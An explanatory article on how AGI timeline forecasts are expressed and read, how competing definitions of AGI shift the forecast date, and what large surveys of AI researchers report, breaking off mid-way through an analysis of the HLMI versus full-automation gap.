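# When experts expect artificial general intelligence, and how its definition changes the date

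## What does an AGI forecast say, and how should it be read?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds. Forecasts of its arrival, which people in the field call timelines, come from surveys of researchers, standing panels of experts, websites where anyone can post a prediction, and mathematical models of AI progress. Governments and companies want these forecasts because preparation takes years. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

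The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly answers questions about the future of AI. In April and May 2026, its experts' median year for AGI was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Six months later, the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

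The two groups disagree about how fast AI will progress, and they also date different events. LEAP's AGI is a product on the market, at a limited price, that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every desk occupation. TED-AI has to outdo the best experts but doesn't have to be for sale. It has the earlier date despite its harder test of skill, so the definitions can't explain the gap unless one expects decades to pass between building such a system and selling it. The groups also had different evidence. A November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic influenced the AI Futures authors most, and no panelist could have read it in May.

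LEAP and the AI Futures Project write down the events they forecast, but in casual talk "timelines" can refer to almost anything. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists possible meanings, including the first system with some particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, the moment when AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Any two of these could be years apart.

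### A timeline is a curve

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years rather than picking one. The usual way to write this down is a cumulative probability curve, which gives the chance that the event will have happened by the end of each year. The curve never falls, but it may not reach 100%, because the event may never happen.

Here is an invented forecaster, writing at the end of 2026.

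| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 7% | 17% |
| 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| 2031 | 7% | 32% |
| 2032 | 6% | 38% |
| 2033 | 5% | 43% |
| 2034 | 4% | 47% |
| 2035 | 3% | 50% |
| 2036–2040 | 13% | 63% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 75% |
| 2051–2100 | 13% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | – |

The last column is the curve. It reaches 10% in 2028, 25% in 2030, 50% in 2035 and 75% in 2050. People usually quote the 50% year, which is the median. "My median is 2035" means the forecaster sees even odds that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year. It doesn't mean "around 2035", because this forecaster also gives a one in four chance to 2030 or earlier, and a one in four chance to after 2050 or never.

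People quote such a curve either as the year it reaches a given probability or as the probability it gives for a given year, which makes forecasts look less comparable than they are. LEAP's experts gave the year in which their curve crosses 50%, while AI Futures gave the probability by the end of 2027. Our invented forecaster would answer "2035" to the first kind of question and "4%" to the second while holding the same opinion.

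A forecast's median can also move later as time passes without the forecaster changing their mind about AI. Suppose 2030 ends with no AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 25% probability assigned to 2027 through 2030 is ruled out, and the remaining 75% becomes the whole distribution. Half of that remainder lies before the point where the original curve reached 62.5%, which is in 2040. The median has therefore moved from 2035 to 2040, as the original curve implied.

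Each panel member's curve has a median year, and the panel's median is the middle one when those years are put in order. A panel with a median of 2050 can include people who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2090.

### Why the most likely year comes early

In the middle column of the table, 2030 has the highest chance of any single year, at 8%. This most likely year, called the mode, comes five years before the median. Even so, the forecaster sees a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2030.

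The most likely year and the median year differ because the probabilities are right-skewed, meaning they climb quickly to a peak and then trail off over decades. AGI can't arrive earlier than now, but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025), Max Harms explained that a hardware breakthrough could speed things up, but not by as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow them down. At the time, the curves on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both peaked around the end of 2027 and had their medians in 2031.

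The same thing happens to anyone who forecasts by repeatedly asking what will most likely happen next. Say a milestone needs four steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year, a 10% chance of taking half a year and a 30% chance of taking three years. Adding up the most likely durations gives four years. But a single slow step adds two years, and the other three can save only a year and a half even if they are all fast, so the milestone arrives within four years only if no step is slow. The chance of that is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) explained that steps can go much slower than expected but only so much faster, because every step takes some time.

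In the best-known case of this confusion, many readers took the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) for a prediction. *AI 2027* describes the coming years in dated episodes, with superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The team has since added a note that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had already acknowledged at the launch that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

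By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, then reported a delay by comparing newer median-based dates with the old most likely year, 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that this is the wrong comparison. Starting from 2027 makes the delay look longer than it was.

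### Forecasts with an "if" in them

The LEAP experts' 2050 is a conditional forecast: it holds only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute asked first how likely AGI was before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked in which year AGI would come, supposing that it did come before 2100. The 2050 answers the second question. To take the condition away, multiply:

chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

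So the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and their unconditional 50% year is later. The 40% is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and there may be no expert who gave both. The correction shrinks as the first answer gets closer to 100%. The invented forecaster in the table gives 88% by 2100, and under the same condition the median would be 2034 instead of 2035.

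Other conditions are about what people will choose to do. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. Someone who expects governments to slow it could accept all their reasoning about the technology and still predict a later year.

Some forecasts assume a certain level of AI progress and predict its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports two forecasts of yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050: 500,000 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Neither number is an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. Similarly, in a pilot survey, METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people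 with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) what would follow in several hypothetical scenarios. The respondents may have thought those scenarios improbable.

### What would settle the question

A forecast is only as definite as its resolution criteria, the written test that decides whether and when the event has happened. In LEAP's AGI question, AGI exists once more than half of the panelists agree that it does, based on the definition they were given. A forecaster therefore has to predict both when AI will meet the definition and when most panelists will agree that it has. If a system met the definition in 2040 and the panel took three years to be convinced, the right answer would be 2043.

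Tests of this kind are easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute once misread its own. In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, it described three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of panelists would pick each one when the time came. Its report then presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, which are a different quantity. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would correctly answer 25% for rapid progress while giving it no chance of happening. A critic raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), and the institute corrected its wording.

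Tests for AGI also differ in the stage of development or adoption they measure. A company can build an AI system long before selling it, and customers can buy it long before most workplaces reorganise around it. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

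No one knows how long the gaps will be, and past technologies have spread both slowly and quickly. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, since software needs no new wiring. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption. But for legal or strategic reasons, a company could keep a system internal for some time. In that case TED-AI would have arrived and LEAP's AGI would not, because LEAP's definition requires the system to be on sale.

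### Where the numbers come from

One of the two ways to produce a date is to ask people. Surveys question a large number of researchers, panels such as LEAP return to the same people repeatedly, and platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions that their users can revise on any day. Asking people draws on knowledge that nobody has put into a dataset, but the answers shift with the wording of the question, and no one has a track record on AGI itself. Platforms also need a test that somebody can check. Such a test is usually narrower than what people mean by AGI, and so easier to pass, which Sarma and colleagues think makes the dates on platforms come out early.

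The other way to forecast AGI is to argue from something measurable. A forecaster can take a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power used to train AI, and extend the line. Or they can build a model, with equations for what drives progress and what happens once AI starts to do AI research. This approach rests on data and makes its assumptions explicit, but someone still has to judge how far along the line AGI lies.

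That last problem is serious, as the AI Futures Project's original model shows. The model used METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, to forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to that moment, or whether any finite one does, so even a perfectly regular trend could leave the date open.

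In practice, forecasters mix the two methods. Panelists look at trend lines before they answer, and modellers adjust their models' output. The AI Futures Project publishes both its model's raw output and what it calls "all-things-considered" forecasts. In January 2026, Eli Lifland's own median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the help AI might give to chip design and the wider economy.

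## What do people mean by AGI?

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, but hardly anyone noticed. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently proposed it as the title for a book by several AI researchers. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the group had already rejected "Real AI" and wasn't happy with "Synthetic Intelligence". By then people were calling spam filters AI, and the researchers wanted a name for the field's original aim of building a machine with the whole range of human intelligence.

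Legg and the book's editor, Ben Goertzel, described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) ask which tasks and which people this wording refers to. Everyone who has tried to define AGI precisely has had to answer both questions.

### The choices that move the date

Definitions of AGI differ most obviously in how many tasks a system must handle, which could be most, 90%, or all of them. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage picked ten very different tasks and proposed treating success at eight as strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The large surveys of AI researchers use a much stricter milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task.

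Definitions of AGI that compare an AI with humans may mean the median adult, a skilled professional, a top expert, or all of humanity together. No one is skilled in every occupation, so an AI that matched the median professional in each one would have a wider range than any person. The reference group also changes what a percentile means. Most adults can't read Japanese, so an AI that read it badly would still do better than the median adult, but worse than the median person who has learned it.

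Cost matters because an AI could do an accountant's work but cost more than the accountant. A definition without a price limit is met as soon as an AI can do the work, however expensive it is. The definitions of HLMI and LEAP's AGI both include a price limit, which can only make their dates later.

Most published definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but aren't a precondition for AGI. A definition that requires AGI to cook in a stranger's kitchen, one of five tests Marcus proposed in 2022, can't be met until robots are good enough too.

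People also disagree about whether to define AGI by its abilities or its economic effect. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object that the iPhone can bring in billions without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues would call a system AGI once it has demonstrated the required performance, even if nobody deploys it, because deployment also depends on legal and social hurdles. That makes sense for tracking the technology, but a government planning for unemployment needs to know when the economic effects will come.

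Definitions also differ on whether ability means what a system can do today or what it could learn to do. In 2015 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. An AI trained for a thousand occupations but unable to learn another would pass a test of present skill without meeting Shanahan's definition. A system that knew little at the start but learned as fast as a bright apprentice would meet his definition, even though it would initially fail the test of present skill.

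### Work of economic value

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" suggests anything over half, but the charter doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, or at what cost. It's also unclear whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. But plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, and a forecaster who counts them will give a later date than one who counts only office jobs.

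Morris and colleagues also object that some parts of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They add that the emphasis on economic value suggests a system must be deployed to count as AGI, since one that stays in the laboratory produces none. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses looser wording, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

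For several years a lot of money depended on when AGI arrived, because under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft its arrival would affect how long the two companies shared revenue and which OpenAI technology Microsoft could use. In October 2025 they agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Six months later they dropped the idea, according to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). OpenAI now shares revenue until 2030 and Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, whether or not AGI arrives. The same month that they dropped the idea, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles for the company. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that AGI is less prominent in them than in the company's charter.

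### Levels and profiles

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
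| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman (artificial superintelligence) | Better than every human |

A "skilled adult" is someone who has the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the AI only with people fluent in English. In September 2023, the team rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They thought Competent AGI was closest to what most people had meant by AGI, but they matched the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. They didn't propose a test, but they expected a system to need to pass a very high share of tasks at a given level. They thought the share probably wouldn't be 100%, because people aren't consistent across all tasks either.

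In March 2026 a DeepMind team described how such a test could work in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The team divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, producing outputs (from text to movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. An AI and a large sample of people would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, and the AI's result for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperformed. The team doesn't say which results would amount to AGI, and it would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile on all ten.

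Their sample would represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 levels compare an AI with people who have the relevant skill. In any field that takes training, the median of the wider group is easier to beat. A system could therefore score above the median on all ten faculties and still fall short of Competent AGI. The profiles in their paper are hypothetical and only illustrate the method. Good tests are still missing for much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

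### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each domain is worth ten points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. They leave out physical skills and count an AI as AGI if it scores 100.

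GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, and zero for storing long-term memories. As of August 2026, the latest score on the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues was still 57, although much stronger models had come out.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that borrowing from psychology prevents anyone from quietly dropping the domains an AI fails, but that people still had to choose how to adapt the tests to AI and how to weight them. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the domains equally. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories gets nine points for the pair, and Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of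 AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and proposes a measure based on coherence across domains.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a system scoring 90 overall with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total. The weights also matter less than they seem to, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100, whatever the weights. They do affect how close AI looks before then, and when it reaches any lower threshold. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system could reach 95 with only half marks for storing long-term memories.

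### Learning something new

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, since a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

The current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. The AI has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as features the test shares with real work. The score depends on the square of the AI's efficiency compared with a person's. If a person needs 10 steps and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%.

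When the test came out in March 2026, people solved every environment on their first try and every leading model scored under 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with such software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, he also reported.

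Whether AI solved ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 depends on whether the extra software counts as part of the AI. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because that is what people will use, but they admit this is like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating office processes.

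Here is how the main definitions compare. None of them sets a limit on cost.

| Definition | Breadth | Compared with | Physical work | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, not specified further | Unclear | Better performance, with a high degree of autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Median adult with the relevant skill | Not required | Performance, including at learning new skills |
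| Hendrycks and colleagues | All ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | Left out | Full marks on adapted human tests |
| Chollet | Unfamiliar tasks in general | Human efficiency at learning | Not required | Learning from little experience |

### Why strict definitions come late

Suppose AGI has to keep a company's books, learn a new job over several months, and cook in a stranger's kitchen. It arrives when AI acquires the last of these abilities. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the dates of the three, then

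T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃)

P(T ≤ t) ≤ the smallest of P(T₁ ≤ t), P(T₂ ≤ t) and P(T₃ ≤ t)

AI can't do all three by 2035 unless it can cook by then, so the chance of AGI by 2035 is at most the chance that AI can cook by 2035. It is usually lower, because AI might be able to cook by then but still lack one of the other abilities. The table uses invented chances and assumes that the three abilities are independent, meaning that learning whether AI has one by 2035 wouldn't change the chances of the others.

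| By the end of | Bookkeeping | New job | Cooking | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 34% | 5% |
| 2035 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| 2040 | 95% | 85% | 70% | 94% | 57% |

For 2035, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. If we draw straight lines between the rows, the chance of at least two reaches 50% in 2032, and the chance of all three reaches 50% in 2039. A forecaster with these beliefs would give a median date seven years later for "all" than for "most".

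Independence isn't realistic, since faster AI research would probably help with all three. Say there is a 60% chance that research goes fast and a 40% chance that it goes slowly. In the fast case, the chances by 2035 are 100% for bookkeeping, 90% for the new job and 75% for cooking. In the slow case they are 75%, 40% and 12.5%. Averaged over the two cases, each ability has the same chance as before, but now they tend to arrive together:

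fast: 1 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675

slow: 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.0375

overall: 0.6 × 0.675 + 0.4 × 0.0375 = 0.42

The chance of all three by 2035 has risen from about 32% to 42%. If cooking were certain to come last, the chance would be 50%, the formula's maximum.

When a definition of AGI lists many abilities, the chance of meeting it by a given year depends heavily on how strongly those abilities are linked. If twenty abilities are independent and each has a 95% chance of arriving by that year, the chance of having them all is only 36%. If one advance would bring all twenty, the chance is close to 95%. People who expect AI to take over AI research tend to assume something like the second case, at least for work that doesn't require a body.

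The last item an AI masters may also be one nobody cares about. The speed domain in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework includes reaction times and how many circles an AI can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds, and GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 on it. In principle, an AI could do every office job in the world and still score below 100 because it was slow with a mouse. AI can therefore meet a very strict definition well after the changes that people wanted to forecast.

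### Does AGI already exist?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked Brockman whether his statement was an official announcement, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for the company's mission.

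*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) had made a more careful case in *Nature* that February. In it, four academics judge AI as we judge people, by accumulating evidence rather than by one decisive test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The academics argue that the best language models already meet the first two. Few people ever make a revolutionary breakthrough, and we still consider the rest generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" AGI is here.

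Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google would date AGI earlier still. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

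Morris and colleagues replied to the 2023 argument by saying that generality isn't enough, because a model that can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably right doesn't yet perform well enough. That objection is now much weaker in mathematics, where models solve famous open problems, but it still applies to long, messy office tasks.

Musser also quotes two AGI pioneers who don't think today's systems qualify. Joscha Bach argues that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, and would learn better than people do from much less text. This is close to Chollet's standard, but Chen and colleagues don't require it. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is strange under Goertzel's own early definition, which requires only what people can typically do.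 The lack of creativity would be a real shortfall, if Goertzel is right about it.

One can also reject the comparison between people and language models. Chen and colleagues judge both by their behaviour, but engineers designed the models and trained them to predict text, whereas nobody fully understands how human minds work. This may be a good reason not to call the models intelligent, but it makes little difference to a forecast of which tasks AI will be able to do.

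Claims that a system is AGI are also harder to assess because the evidence often comes from several systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That looks like the kind of breakthrough Chen and colleagues put in their superhuman tier. But a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. If AGI has to be a single system, the proof is little evidence of whether Astra qualifies.

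### A matter of degree

Whether AGI has arrived may not have a yes-or-no answer. AI improves gradually and unevenly, and human level isn't a natural boundary. Goertzel calls it "an arbitrary point". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 2024 Altman said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably disagree about the month or even the year. According to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to find the turning point even afterwards.

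This is a good argument against asking for *the* date of AGI. But people can still forecast when AI will cross a threshold they have written down, just as parents can say when a growing child passed 150 centimetres. Each level that Morris and colleagues propose would have its own date, and the years between them would show how fast AI was moving through the human range. Mowshowitz similarly thinks there will be no exact minute when AI starts improving itself, but that it's still useful to speak of a point by which it has clearly begun.

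Even if experts agreed on a threshold, they would still disagree about dates. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

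## What do AI researchers say in large surveys?

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when AI would reach human level. Two groups had attended conferences on AGI or the theory of AI, one belonged to the Greek association for AI, and the last was the 100 most-cited authors in the field. About 170 of the 550 people replied. The groups' median estimates for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching human level ranged from 2040 to 2050.

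Müller and Bostrom defined human level as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". This standard is easier to meet than those in later surveys, because the machine has to do only most professions, needs only to match a typical worker, and can cost any amount. Sarma and colleagues use the same wording to describe the results of a newer series of surveys, but those results come from a much stricter question.

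The newer series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues to forecast two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when they could take over every occupation. The table shows the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, according to the researchers' combined forecast.

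| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from two venues | 21% | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 authors from two venues | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but that doesn't seem to explain the jump. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared the 2023 respondents from the original two venues with the rest and found that their opinions were very similar.

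The same researchers changed their minds much less about specific tasks. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and on average the 50% date moved only one year earlier. Eleven of the 32 dates moved later. The date for doing everything moved by thirteen years, or by 48 for FAOL, so it's odd that the dates for particular tasks hardly moved. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their view of any one problem.

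AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. By then, some of the answers were out of date. The median estimate for when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its solution to one Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the same month the survey results came out.

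### Who takes part

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six venues the previous year and found email addresses for 92% of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded. If the other 85% expected AGI much earlier or much later than those who responded, the published dates don't accurately describe the field's views.

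AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025, argues that nonresponse probably did little damage to the results. A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but its results suggested a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. AI Impacts offered people $50 to take part, after a pilot showed that payment clearly raised the response rate, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

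The team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, but made up only around a tenth of those invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 16% less likely than average to take part, and those who took part expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date.

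Most of the other checks test whether people worried about AI risk inflated the survey's estimates of human extinction. Grace shows, for instance, that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as the whole group. That is reassuring about the risk estimates, but it doesn't show whether people with unusual timelines were more likely to reply.

Even if every researcher responded, the results could still be biased, because people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to go into AI research. Sarma and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Publishing at a top venue also doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at it.

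### Tasks and occupations

HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, and the survey defines an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Both questions tell respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both add, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

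These definitions are very demanding. Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. Occupations also include physical work, such as plumbing and nursing. Neither question is about cognitive AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled people only at work that doesn't require a body. Someone who expected cognitive AGI in 2030 and good robots in 2050 should have answered 2050 or later to both questions.

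In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups' answers should come from the questions rather than the people. The 10% and 50% years here are from Grace and colleagues, and the others are from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalyses the same data.

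| Chance that it is feasible | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

The order of these dates makes no sense if one takes the definitions literally. An accountant's occupation consists of tasks, such as checking invoices and talking to clients. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of the accountant's tasks, and those of everyone else. So FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI:

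P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(HLMI by year t)

The researchers' answers show the reverse at every level of probability. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years, so the result isn't limited to one sample. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities, some of which can be tested with the survey's data.

**An occupation may be more than its tasks.** A teacher explains fractions and marks homework, but also has to get thirty children through a year. Someone could expect a machine to manage each task long before it can combine them into a job. This explanation works only if respondents read "every task" as "every small task", as some may well have done. The HLMI wording doesn't limit tasks to short ones, and getting a class through a year is also something a worker does.

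**Only the HLMI question rules out disasters.** It tells people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question doesn't. A respondent who expected a world war could therefore give an early date for HLMI and a late one for FAOL without contradiction. We can work out how likely disruption would have to be. Among people who gave probabilities for set years, the average chance of HLMI within 40 years was 54.6%, and the average chance of FAOL within 50 years was 24.7%. If the two are the same event and only disruption separates them, then

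chance of no disruption ≤ 24.7 / 54.6 ≈ 0.45

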